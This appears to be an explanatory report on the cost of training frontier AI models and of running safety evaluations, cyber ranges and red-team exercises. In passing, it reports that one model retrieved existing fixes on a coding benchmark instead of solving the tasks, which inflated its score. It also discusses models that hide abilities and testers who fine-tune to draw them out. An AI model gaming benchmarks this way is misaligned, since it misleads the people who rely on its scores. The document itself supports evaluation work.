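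For each token a model writes, the GPU has to read all the weights the model uses from memory. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes and is used in only two operations, or one per byte. An H100 can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so it runs at about a third of 1% of its peak speed when writing a single answer. If it writes several hundred answers at once, it can use each weight it reads for all of them. But it also has to keep a record of each answer's text so far in memory, which limits how many it can write at once.

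*An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation* (2026) measured the gain from generating many answers at once on one H100. For one small audio model, MFU rose from about 0.1% to 10%. An even smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters, reached only 3.3%, which the paper attributes to the limited speed of the GPU's memory. These figures may not apply to frontier models, but they show that an MFU of 10% can be a good result for generation. Developers can keep chips busy more consistently with inference than with training, as The Information points out, but the MFU of those busy chips is usually lower. A company that used much of its fleet to generate text would therefore have a low overall MFU even if nothing was wrong.

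Attempts also vary greatly in length. *Moebius* (2026), a paper on serving mixture-of-experts models, recorded 18,432 answers to mathematics problems over nine rounds of generation. The questions were short and similar in length, but some answers ran to the limit of about 32,000 tokens. The number of answers in progress fell slowly towards the end of each round, so the GPUs had less and less work. If the average attempt has 8,000 tokens and the longest has 32,000, only about a quarter of the available places are in use on average over the round.

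*Moebius* cites reports that generating attempts takes 65–85% of the time in reinforcement learning. If generation and training run on separate GPUs and take turns, the training GPUs are idle during generation, and the generation GPUs are idle for the other 15–35% of the time. Running both tasks on the same GPUs avoids this waiting, but the GPUs still use very little of their capacity while the longest attempts finish.

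### What asynchronous designs gain

Asynchronous reinforcement learning lets generation continue while the trainer updates the model. Some attempts then come from a slightly older version of the weights, which can make learning less stable if the versions differ too much.

*MOLT* (2026) provides the clearest comparison of synchronous and asynchronous training. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 16 GPUs both ways, and 12,000 updates took 164.8 hours synchronously and 68.6 hours asynchronously. Halfway through, average accuracy on five mathematics tests was almost the same, at 48.9% and 48.8%. The asynchronous run took 42% of the time on the same number of GPUs, so at least 58% of the synchronous run's GPU time was avoidable. Running generation and training at the same time could at most have halved the total time, so some of the speedup must have come from not waiting for the longest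 attempts.

Other comparisons found gains of a similar size. *Asynchronous On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), in which a model learns from a version of itself, reports that asynchronous training ran 2.0 to 2.3 times as fast as synchronous training on models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. But the asynchronous version also transferred only a small set of updated weights between the trainer and the generator, so not all of the gain came from asynchrony.

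*MCP-Universe RL* (2026) tested software-engineering tasks, in which the model also has to wait for its tools. Each training step took 572 seconds with generation and training on separate GPUs, about half as long as when they shared GPUs and took turns. The comparison held the number of simultaneous attempts constant, but not necessarily the number of GPUs, so the gain per chip could be smaller. The trainer used attempts that were at most one update old, which limits the risk that outdated attempts harm learning.

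These speed-ups measure idle time only indirectly. The trainer MFU in *ThunderSync* is a more direct measure because it includes time spent waiting for attempts. It therefore rises whenever the cycle gets shorter, even if the chips calculate no faster. *ThunderSync* repeats the test three times and discards the first four of 40 updates, when the software is still compiling code and reserving memory. However, trainer MFU covers only the trainer's GPUs. In a system like Reflection AI's, where most of the hardware does inference, a high trainer MFU is little evidence of how well the company is using the rest.

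Reflection AI has shown that asynchronous training can work on a large cluster. Its run for Beam used 10,500 GB300 GPUs for four weeks and generated more than 100 million attempts. But without a synchronous run of the same size to compare it with, it is unclear whether the twofold gains on small models also apply at that scale.

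## Working out the cost and length of a run

Rearranging the useful-compute identity gives the length of a run:

**days = operations ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × MFU × effective training time × 86,400)**

The 86,400 converts seconds to days. The cost follows from the length:

**cost = number of chips × days × 24 × price per GPU-hour**

A team that has measured its training speed can calculate the length of a run by dividing the number of training tokens by the tokens processed per second. In an example from NVIDIA's benchmark instructions, a job that processes 161,280 tokens a second needs about 72 days for a trillion tokens. That figure assumes the job never stops, so the planner still has to divide it by the effective training time, expressed as a fraction of total time.

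### Checking the formula on Llama 3

Training Meta's largest Llama 3 model took 3.8 × 10^25 operations on up to 16,384 H100s. With a peak of 989 trillion operations a second per chip and an MFU of 40%, the run would take 68 days without stoppages. At 90% effective training time, it would take 75 days, or 29.7 million GPU-hours.

Meta's published total for this model is 30.84 million GPU-hours, which would be 78 days on 16,384 GPUs. The formula's estimate is within about 4% of that total. Some of the gap may come from the last stages of training, when longer texts lowered MFU to 38%. The 78 days only approximates the calendar length, because Meta used just 8,192 GPUs for part of the run.

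The published total can also be used to check utilisation. An H100 running at its peak would perform 1.1 × 10^26 operations in 30.84 million hours, so the run achieved about 35% of the chips' theoretical peak. This percentage is the product of MFU and effective training time. Meta also gives a total of 39.3 million GPU-hours, but that covers all three sizes of the model, and using it by mistake would give 27%.

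Meta counted interruptions to the Llama 3 run over a 54-day period, which is often mistaken for the length of the whole run. Finishing in 54 days would have required an MFU of 50% with no downtime, but Meta's best reported MFU was 43%. At 40% MFU and 90% effective training time, 54 days is enough for about 72% of the training.

### A run 13 times as large

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 5 × 10^26 operations on 100,000 H100s. At 40% MFU, this takes 146 days if nothing fails. Meta calculated that a cluster of this size would have 80% effective training time with its system for restarting one replica at a time, and 44% without it. The run would take 183 days at 80% and 332 days at 44%.

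At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the cluster costs $6 million a day whether or not it is training. The 183-day run therefore costs about $1.1 billion and the 332-day run about $2.0 billion. If Daly's formula is right and ordinary restarts leave 54% of the time for training, the run would take about nine months and cost $1.6 billion.

The table gives the length in days for other values of MFU. Multiplying by $6 million gives the cost.

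| MFU | No downtime | 80% effective training time | 44% effective training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 293 | 366 | 665 |
| 30% | 195 | 244 | 443 |
| 40% | 146 | 183 | 332 |
| 50% | 117 | 146 | 266 |

A one-percentage-point increase in effective training time saves more when the starting point is lower. Going from 80% to 81% saves about two days, or $14 million, while going from 44% to 45% saves a week, or $44 million.

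A single MFU for the whole run can be misleading if part of the training is reinforcement learning, which uses the chips less fully. If a tenth of the operations in this example ran at 10% MFU and the rest at 40%, the run would take 190 days instead of 146, excluding downtime. A planner should calculate the days for each stage separately and add them up.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use the same cost formula but leave out effective training time, so their MFU has to account for downtime as well. For pretraining, they assume an MFU of 15–35% on H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. Those ranges would put the cost of the 5 × 10^26 run between $0.6 billion and $2.8 billion. For reinforcement learning, they give an MFU of 5–20% in the main text but 1–10% in the appendix,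 so the cost of that stage could differ by a factor of two or more depending on which range they used.

### What a GPU-hour costs

The $2.50 in the example is slightly below the market price in late 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of transactions was $2.74 per H100-hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. At those prices the 183-day run would cost $1.2 billion or $1.5 billion. The advertised median comes from only 36 listings, and a customer renting 100,000 GPUs would negotiate its own price.

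Epoch AI used about $2 per H100-hour as the typical price for 2024, but prices have since risen a lot. The hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose 60% in the year to October 2026, according to SemiAnalysis data in Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites data from the trading platform Ornn, in which prices had risen since January by 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200. The rent on an old chip normally falls when a faster one comes out, but in November Nvidia said that some customers renewing multiyear rentals of H100-generation chips were paying up to twice their original rate, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026).

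Rental prices also change quickly. Ornn's H100 price rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to 7 September, according to the Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). On the same day, an H200 cost $4.56 and a B200 $6.75. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same peak speed, so it costs 39% more per theoretical operation. The B200 costs about twice as much as the H100 and is a little more than twice as fast, so a job that uses both equally well would cost about the same on either.

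The shortage shows some signs of easing. SpaceX cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell GPUs without a long contract from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12 in November, according to a SemiAnalysis report covered in IT之家's *降幅约 20%~35%：报告称马斯克 SpaceX 降价出租 AI 算力*. It was offering capacity for early 2027 at around $5. The gap between these quotes and Ornn's $6.75 for a B200 shows how much the terms matter. S&P Global Energy, which has started publishing daily GPU prices, assesses on-demand and interruptible rentals separately. Interruptible GPUs are usually cheaper because the provider can take them back, but a synchronous job would stop each time that happened.

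The developer of a large training run probably can't pay for chips by the hour. Hindustan Times reports that cloud providers now require multiyear contracts, often with as much as 30% up front. Even a one-year contract for 100,000 H100s at $2.50 per chip per hour costs $2.2 billion. The developer owes that amount whether the run takes 183 days or 332, so the roughly 150 extra days of downtime don't add to the bill, but they do leave less time to use the chips for other work.

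### When more chips stop helping

If MFU and effective training time stayed the same, doubling the number of chips would halve the length of the run at no extra cost. But larger clusters fail more often. Leaving aside the small losses to saving and repeated work, Daly's formula makes useful output proportional to the number of chips times e^(−R/M), where R is the restart time and M the MTTF. This is highest when M has fallen to equal R:

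**chips at peak output = GPU-hours per failure ÷ restart time in hours**

With one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours and a 10-minute restart, this gives the earlier figure of 300,000 chips. The table applies the full formula to the 5 × 10^26 FLOP run, with 2.5-second saves, 40% MFU and $2.50 per GPU-hour.

| H100s | Average time between failures | Effective training time | Days | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
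| 25,000 | 2 hours | 90% | 653 | $1.0 billion |
| 50,000 | 1 hour | 82% | 359 | $1.1 billion |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 68% | 215 | $1.3 billion |
| 200,000 | 15 minutes | 48% | 154 | $1.8 billion |
| 300,000 | 10 minutes | 34% | 145 | $2.6 billion |
| 400,000 | 7.5 minutes | 24% | 154 | $3.7 billion |

Adding chips stops being worth the money well before it stops shortening the run. Going from 100,000 chips to 200,000 shortens the run by two months, at about $9 million per day saved, while going from 200,000 to 300,000 shortens it by only eight more days, at over $90 million per day.

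At Meta's higher failure rate, with 18 minutes between failures on 100,000 GPUs, the peak comes at 180,000 GPUs. The simple subtraction that Salpekar and colleagues used to get 44% gives a peak of 90,000, but it is too pessimistic when failures are random, so 180,000 is the better estimate. If 90,000 were right, removing 10,000 GPUs from the 100,000-GPU cluster would finish the run a few days sooner.

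The number of chips at which output peaks depends just as much on restart time. Halving restart time to five minutes doubles that number, and recovering one replica at a time also raises it. The table assumes that restart time and MFU stay the same at every cluster size. Both tend to get worse as a cluster grows, so output would peak at fewer chips than the table shows, but nobody has published measurements of how many fewer at these sizes.

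### How long a run should last

A developer with too few chips could train for longer, but the model would be out of date when it was released, because other developers would have started later with better chips and algorithms. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) calculates when this makes a long run pointless.

They imagine a developer with a fixed budget who wants the best possible model by a certain date and has to choose when to buy chips and start. If the computing power a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate *g* per year, a run of *L* years gets chips that are worse by a factor of e^(−gL) than those on sale at the deadline. The total compute is proportional to:

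**L × e^(−gL)**

This is largest when L = 1/g. Sevilla and colleagues put hardware progress at 0.281 a year, which gives a limit of about 3.6 years. Better algorithms also shorten the limit, since a developer usually has to settle on a training method at the start. Adding the rate of algorithmic progress, 0.541 a year, lowers the limit to about 1.2 years, which is the article's headline figure of 14–15 months.

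Growing budgets are another reason to wait, and including them shortens the limit to 6.5 months. But a developer may not have to wait for the money if it can add new chips during a run. Sevilla and colleagues added this case in May 2026 and calculated a limit of 10.2 months, well below the headline figure, which assumes a fixed budget.

Epoch AI now estimates that each year algorithms improve threefold and hardware provides 1.35 times as much computing power per dollar. These rates put the limit on the length of a run at 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months that mostly reflects uncertainty about the pace of algorithmic progress. The length of training runs for the largest language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. If that continued, runs would reach the limit around May 2027 (90% interval: August 2025 to September 2029). Longer runs have supplied about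 a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so once runs stopped getting longer, developers would need to add chips faster to keep compute growing at the same rate.

A run can be a few months shorter or longer than the ideal 8.6 months and lose little value. With Epoch AI's central rates, the formula gives six-month and twelve-month runs 94% of the value of an 8.6-month run, and an 18-month run 70%. The 332-day run in the example is longer than ideal, but by this measure the extra length reduces its value by only about 3%.

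The downtime itself matters far more. It reduces the output of short and long runs in the same proportion, so it doesn't change the best length. A developer that stops after 8.6 months, however much downtime it has, would complete about 7.2 × 10^26 operations at 80% effective training time and 3.9 × 10^26 at 44%. The failures would leave its model less thoroughly trained but wouldn't delay the release.

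The model fits rented chips less well. Sevilla and colleagues point out that if prices are falling and the cloud has plenty of capacity, a developer should wait as long as possible and then train briefly on a huge number of GPUs. Neither condition held in 2026. If each year rents kept rising by 35% and algorithms improved threefold, waiting would make the compute more expensive, and the best length would be about 15 months. Multiyear contracts also make renting more like buying.

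Actual runs have mostly been shorter than any of these limits. Llama 3 took about two and a half months of computing, and Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is 90 to 165 days. Sevilla and colleagues expect uncertainty about next year's chips and methods to make developers reluctant to tie up a cluster for long. Bugs can also force a developer to throw away a half-finished run, which is a bigger loss if the run is long.

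Release dates can also cut training short, and a commercial deadline a few months away is a tighter limit than the arrival of better chips. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI used less compute for the final training of GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, partly because scaling up the new kind of training would have taken more time and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. This inference was made from outside the company, but it is plausible.

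### The final run as a share of research spending

The runs priced so far are final training runs, which produce the model that a developer releases. Before a final run, developers do trial runs at smaller sizes, test new methods, generate synthetic data and train models that they never release. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which less than $500 million (9.6%) went to final training runs.

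Both numbers in that ratio are rough. Press reports of OpenAI's investor documents gave $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI took that to mean two years and counted $2 billion of research. Assuming three years would make the share 8%, and assuming no spreading would make it 12%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on this guess. The documents date from September 2024 and include a forecast for the last quarter.

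Epoch AI estimated the cost of each model released up to the end of March 2025. It based its estimate for GPT-4.5 on the size of the cluster (40,000 to 100,000 H100s), the length of the run and the rental price. The low end of all three gives $130 million and the high end gives $1.2 billion, although all three are unlikely to be at the same extreme.

Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their compute spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up 22.6% of research and development compute at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. MiniMax's figure is uncertain because much of it comes from one video model, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. The sample is only three companies, but their budgets range from $141 million to $5 billion, and each spent less than a quarter on final runs.

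These are shares of spending. Final runs tend to use their chips better than experiments do, because experiments involve more failed jobs, debugging and waiting. If OpenAI's final runs had twice the MFU of its other research, they would have accounted for about 17% of the operations.

Even a very large final run now uses only a small share of a leading developer's chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and that it split its compute that year about equally between research and serving customers. The 100,000 H100s in the example would be 6% of that fleet, or 12% of the research half. At SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers that Epoch AI covers, they would be 16% of the fleet.

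OpenAI's president has said the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The example run would cost about 2% of that at 80% effective training time, or 4% at 44%.

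## Pricing safety evaluations and red-team runs

A frontier training run can cost a billion dollars, whereas one sweep of an expensive public benchmark costs a few thousand. The bill for an evaluation grows with the number of tasks and attempts, and people's time comes on top:

**cost = tasks × attempts per task × (tokens × price per token + sandbox + grading) + training + staff**

The token count includes everything the model reads and writes in one attempt. The sandbox term includes any accelerators the model uses to do the task, and the training term covers fine-tuning before the test. A developer that tests three checkpoints pays each of these costs three times, except the cost of building the tasks.

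The cost of running PaperBench, in which a model tries to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, includes tokens, GPU time and grading. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on a site where developers share AI models, puts the tokens for one attempt by OpenAI's o1 at $400. Twelve hours on an A10, a small Nvidia GPU, adds $18, and grading by a cheaper model adds $66. Twenty papers at $484 each come to $9,680, close to the article's rounded total of $9,500. Grading with o1 instead would cost about $830 a paper, twice as much as the attempt.

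The price per token is easy to get wrong. Providers charge several times more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. Agents mostly read, because the model usually processes the whole history of an attempt again at every step. Providers often cache this repeated text and charge much less for it.

One estimate put the cost of a single attempt by Anthropic's Mythos Preview at $12,500 in a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) hacking test with a limit of 100 million tokens. Crosley, in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, points out that this estimate bills every token at the output price of $125 per million. If every token were billed at the input price of $25 per million, the attempt would cost $2,500, and caching would reduce that further.

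### List prices and a developer's own costs

Most published costs use API prices, which outsiders pay to send requests to a model and which have to cover research, idle machines and profit as well as the chips. A developer testing its own model pays only for the chips. If a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, generating a million tokens takes 2 × 10^17 operations. An H100 running at 10% MFU would take 34 minutes to do this, which costs $1.40 at $2.50 per GPU-hour. OpenAI charged $10 for a million output tokens from GPT-5 in September 2025. GPT-5's size is not public, so this comparison is rough, but a developer's own cost is probably several times lower than the list price.

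That $1.40 is too low if the developer has no idle chips, because the same chips could have served customers who would pay $10 or continued a training run. If 100,000 H100s sit idle for a day while the developer waits for safety results, the delay costs $6 million, even if the tests used only a few thousand dollars' worth of compute.

Scarcity limits how much outside evaluators can use models. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's default spending limit was $5,000 a month even for customers in its highest tier, and that larger evaluations needed special approval. Some testers also told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before its release (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026).

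### What published evaluations cost

Kapoor and colleagues tested nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web navigation, scientific research and customer service. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. The team postponed cybersecurity because its benchmarks were difficult to integrate, so these figures cover general agent tests, not dangerous-capability tests.

The average cost of a sweep ranged from $13 on the cheapest benchmark to over $450 on the most expensive, Online Mind2Web. Kapoor and colleagues didn't run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000. The run would also have taken four months at the default spending limit.

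Cost per attempt seems a safer planning figure than cost per token, because the reported token count is probably incomplete. The total of $40,000 for 2.5 billion tokens works out to $16 per million, which is more than the $15 input price of the most expensive model tested, even though most of an agent's tokens are input.

The table gives the cost of one sweep of several benchmarks, mostly from Hugging Face. The costs are based on hourly rates of $2.50 for an H100 and $1.50 for an A10.

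| Benchmark | One sweep | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 data-analysis tasks | $0.19–$77 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 tasks on websites | $5–$1,610 |
| GAIA | Questions that need web search and reasoning | $8–$2,829 |
| RE-Bench | 7 research-engineering tasks of 8 hours, each on 1–6 H100s | $140–$840, GPUs only |
| MLE-bench | 75 data-science competitions of 24 hours, each on an A10 | About $5,500 |
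| PaperBench | 20 papers to replicate | About $9,500 |

Running all of MLE-bench once takes 1,800 GPU-hours, which cost $2,700, because the model trains other models as part of each task. The remaining cost is for tokens, and OpenAI's o1-preview used 127.5 million input tokens and 15 million output tokens.

Spending more did not reliably produce higher scores. The GAIA sweep that cost about $2,800 solved 28.5% of the tasks, while a different agent solved 57.6% for $1,686. On Online Mind2Web, two combinations of model and scaffold scored two percentage points apart, although one cost $1,577 and the other $171.

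These figures record costs and are a poor guide to current capability, because newer models have replaced o1, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The dollar amounts also go out of date. OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80% after its release, while newer agents can use far more tokens per attempt. A small pilot with the model in question gives a better estimate than scaling up an old total.

### Cutting tasks and repeating sweeps

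Question-and-answer tests can be much smaller than they usually are. Hugging Face cites work by Perlitz and colleagues that cut the compute for HELM, a large collection of language-model tests from Stanford, by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. Another group reduced a 14,000-question test to 100 questions with an error of about 2%. This works because many questions separate strong models from weak ones in the same way, so the answers to a few predict the answers to the rest.

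For agent tasks, the best reduction the article reports is a factor of 2 to 3.5, achieved by keeping only the tasks that 30–70% of earlier attempts solved. Less can be removed from agent benchmarks because they may have only 20 or 50 tasks, and chance affects each long attempt so much that a handful of attempts gives an unstable score. Benchmarks that involve training a model have no general method of reduction.

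Even the smaller saving is doubtful for a safety evaluation. These methods preserve the ranking of models, but a safety evaluation has to show whether a particular model can do something dangerous. Filtering by difficulty removes the tasks that almost no model has solved, which is where a new dangerous ability would first appear. A reduced set is more useful for testing intermediate checkpoints, with the full set kept for release decisions.

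Repeating sweeps raises the cost further. Kapoor and colleagues ran most of their evaluations only once because they couldn't afford more. Eight sweeps of every evaluation would have cost about $320,000. Eight sweeps of PaperBench would cost about $76,000 for a single agent.

A single sweep can be misleading, though. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. The score of the same model and scaffold varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which sweep they picked.

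Repeating an evaluation also measures how consistently an agent succeeds at each task, which a single sweep can't. Hugging Face cites a customer-service benchmark on which an agent's success rate was 60% for one attempt but only 25% when it had to succeed on all eight attempts. If every task had a 60% chance of success, eight successes in a row would happen less than 2% of the time, so the agent must have been reliable on some tasks and unreliable on others. The number of attempts an evaluation needs depends on the claim it is meant to support.

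### Long cyber tasks

Dangerous-capability tests need larger token limits than most public benchmarks, because a low limit can stop a model before it succeeds. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the testing company Irregular, allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after using more than 10 million tokens. The average attempt cost about $10 and none cost more than $60. Irregular's own tasks ranged from under $1 to nearly $100.

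AISI's full set has 96 of these tasks. Five attempts at each would cost about $4,800 at the average price. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, they would cost at most about $1,000, based on what AISI paid per token in its longer tests. The extra spending can change the conclusion. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates how long a task, measured in human working time, the best models can complete 80% of the time. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from roughly 2 hours to 14.

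AISI's longer tests are cyber ranges, simulated networks that the model must attack from start to finish. The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a corporate network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the price of a 100-million-token attempt at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The same attempt cost an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, two models whose weights anyone can download. AISI ran ten attempts per model, which comes to about $850 for each Opus model.

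Even 100 million tokens may be too few, because Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit when AISI tested it. In AISI's data, a task that takes a person an hour needs millions of tokens, and one that takes a week needs billions. At the Opus price, a billion tokens would cost $850, so five attempts at each of 96 such tasks would cost about $410,000. AISI is trying to predict results at high token limits from cheaper runs. If this works, it would avoid much of the expense.

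AISI gave agents time to try an attack, see it fail and try something else. Kapoor and colleagues instead changed how much a model reasoned, which may be why their results seem to conflict with AISI's. They found that a higher reasoning setting failed to improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons, but for Anthropic's models the high setting allowed only 4,096 reasoning tokens. AISI also found that extra tokens helped newer models more than older ones, and made little difference on a health benchmark where the model couldn't check its own work. Testers therefore have the best reason to pay for high token limits on tasks like hacking, where the model can check whether an attempt has worked.

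Irregular suggests choosing the token limit by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. For example, ten attempts at $10 each with two successes cost $50 per success. Cost per success is high when the limit is too low for the model to finish, falls as the limit rises, and rises again once the extra tokens go mostly to attempts that will fail anyway. The minimum is a good estimate of what a criminal trying to save money would spend on an attack. The limit that gives this minimum is too low for finding out what the model can do at all, since a government or a rich criminal group could afford to keep going.

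Evaluating each new checkpoint means paying for the tests again. An early version of Mythos Preview failed to complete AISI's second range, Cooling Tower. AISI then tested a later checkpoint, which completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and another range, The Last Ones, in 6 of 10. A developer that relied on the first result would have underestimated the model it went on to use.

### Fine-tuning a model before testing it

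A model may have an ability that it doesn't show, perhaps because its developer trained it to refuse dangerous requests. Testers can look for such abilities by fine-tuning the model on examples of the relevant task. Developers rarely publish what this costs, but the training formula gives an estimate.

Fine-tuning a model the size of Llama 3 405B on 100 million tokens takes 2.4 × 10^20 operations. At 40% MFU, that is 170 H100-hours, or about $430. A short job may run less efficiently, and at 10% MFU it would cost $1,700. Holding the model's training state takes dozens of GPUs, and 128 would finish the job in a few hours.

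Reinforcement learning costs more because the model has to generate the attempts it learns from. Reflection AI's run for Beam used about 7 million GPU-hours for 100 million attempts, or roughly four GPU-minutes each. At that rate, 100,000 attempts would take 7,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $47,000 at the September B200 price of $6.75 an hour. Reflection AI used GB300s, which are newer and probably more expensive.

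The tests then have to run again on the fine-tuned model. Trying three ways of fine-tuning means testing four models, including the original, which raises the cost of AISI's 96 tasks from $4,800 to about $19,000. Writing good training examples can also take experts many hours. An outside tester can do this work only if the developer provides the weights or a way to fine-tune them.

AISI didn't try to get the best possible performance from the open-weight models in its July comparison, and it expects this made them look slightly weaker than they are. Its $46 and $1.19 figures are therefore prices for ordinary attempts, without fine-tuning.

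### Automated and human red-teaming

Suppose an automated red-team run consists of 10,000 conversations, each using 125,000 tokens across the attacker, target and grader models. At an average of $5 per million tokens, the run costs $6,250.

When human experts do the red-teaming, their fees make up most of the cost. If 30 specialists in biology or security each work 40 hours at $150 an hour, their time costs $180,000, and the tokens they use add little to the total. The hourly rate is an assumption, because rates vary by field and developers seldom disclose them. The same money would pay for nearly 300,000 of the automated conversations, but a grader model may not be able to determine whether laboratory advice would work.

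Expert testing also takes longer to arrange. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the dates that developers have published. OpenAI began recruiting experts about seven months before it launched GPT-4. For GPT-4o, red-teaming started about two and a half months before launch and continued afterwards, and testers received several versions of the model. These dates show how long the exercises lasted but not how many hours the experts worked, so they can't be used to calculate a price.

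Human labour adds to the cost of automated evaluations too. To compare models with humans on RE-Bench, METR collected 71 expert attempts of up to eight hours each. At $150 an hour, those would cost up to $85,000, about a hundred times the highest GPU cost of one sweep. At the same rate, having a person spend 15 minutes reading the transcript of each of the 480 attempts in AISI's set would cost $18,000, compared with $4,800 for the attempts themselves. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search 1,634 transcripts for problems and then checked a sample of its findings by hand, which takes people much less time.

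### Failed attempts and how many reruns to budget for

Operators notice an outright hardware failure in training because it stops the job, but a failure in an evaluation may go unnoticed. For example, if an agent exceeds the provider's request limit and doesn't retry, the scoring software may record a wrong answer. A faulty sandbox can have the same effect.

Kapoor and colleagues found that in roughly 40% of failed tasks across three benchmarks, the agent had met at least one obstacle in its environment, such as a crashed browser or a missing file. Hugging Face misreports this as 40% of all runs on two benchmarks. The obstacles didn't necessarily cause the failures, because agents can often work around them. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the failed tasks the agents would have solved without them.

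Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measured how a sandbox's resource limits affect the rate of infrastructure errors. Anthropic ran the same Claude model with six settings for these limits on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that an agent does by typing commands. Under the strictest setting, which shut down a sandbox as soon as it used more than the benchmark's recommended memory, 5.8% of attempts ended in infrastructure errors. The error rate was 2.1% with three times the recommended resources and 0.5% with no limit.

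The model's score rose by 6 percentage points from the strictest setting to no limit. Up to three times the recommended resources, the change in score could have been chance, since most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6 points, so the extra resources also helped the model solve tasks with methods that need a lot of memory. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points.

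For comparing models, Anthropic recommends a resource limit high enough to prevent crashes but not so high that it makes the tasks easier. On Terminal-Bench, that was about three times the benchmark's recommended resources. For a dangerous-capability test, the score without a limit is closer to the real risk because an attacker can rent a bigger machine. Memory is also cheap compared with the rest of the evaluation.

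Anthropic also noticed that scores seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because the model responded more slowly when many customers were using it. A developer can avoid this by reserving hardware for its evaluations. Outside evaluators usually can't, so they should spread their sweeps over several days.

Isolated errors add little to the cost of an evaluation. If a share *f* of attempts fails for reasons unrelated to the model, getting one valid attempt takes 1/(1 − *f*) tries on average. At Anthropic's worst error rate, that is only 6% more than planned. Testers should use the error log, not the score, to decide which attempts to rerun, because rerunning only the attempts the model got wrong gives it extra chances and inflates its result.

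A mistake in the scaffold or the tasks can invalidate a whole sweep. Kapoor and colleagues spent $1,000 on one customer-service scaffold before discovering that its examples included questions from the test. Successes need checking as well. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, found that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful attempts on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro had retrieved the existing fix instead of working it out. When Cursor blocked access to those fixes, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

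The best protection is to run one sweep, read its transcripts, and pay for the others only once any faults are fixed. At worst the first sweep is then wasted, so the budget should include one spare:

**attempts to budget for = tasks × (planned sweeps + 1) ÷ (1 − f)**

For five sweeps of 96 tasks with 5.8% of attempts lost, this gives about 610 attempts instead of 480, or 27% more. At $10 per attempt, the allowance adds $1,300. An evaluation with one planned sweep has to budget for slightly more than two. A pilot should be used to estimate *f*, because it depends on the sandbox and the tasks as much as on the model.

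Rerunning an evaluation doesn't fix faulty tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. Testers have to fix or exclude such tasks, and report how many they excluded. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure problems. The missing 23 tasks could have changed either model's score by up to 4.6 percentage points.

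## Deciding how many attempts are enough

Testers have to decide what claim they want to support before they choose the number of attempts. Ten attempts can be enough to show that a model can break into a network, but 10,000 may be too few to show that it hardly ever helps someone make a poison.

### Showing that a behaviour is rare

Suppose a developer wants to claim that its model gives a dangerous answer to fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests of a certain kind. It makes *n* independent attempts and gets no dangerous answers. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)^n. At the usual 95% level of confidence, testers rule out any rate that would give a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out is close to:

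**highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ n**

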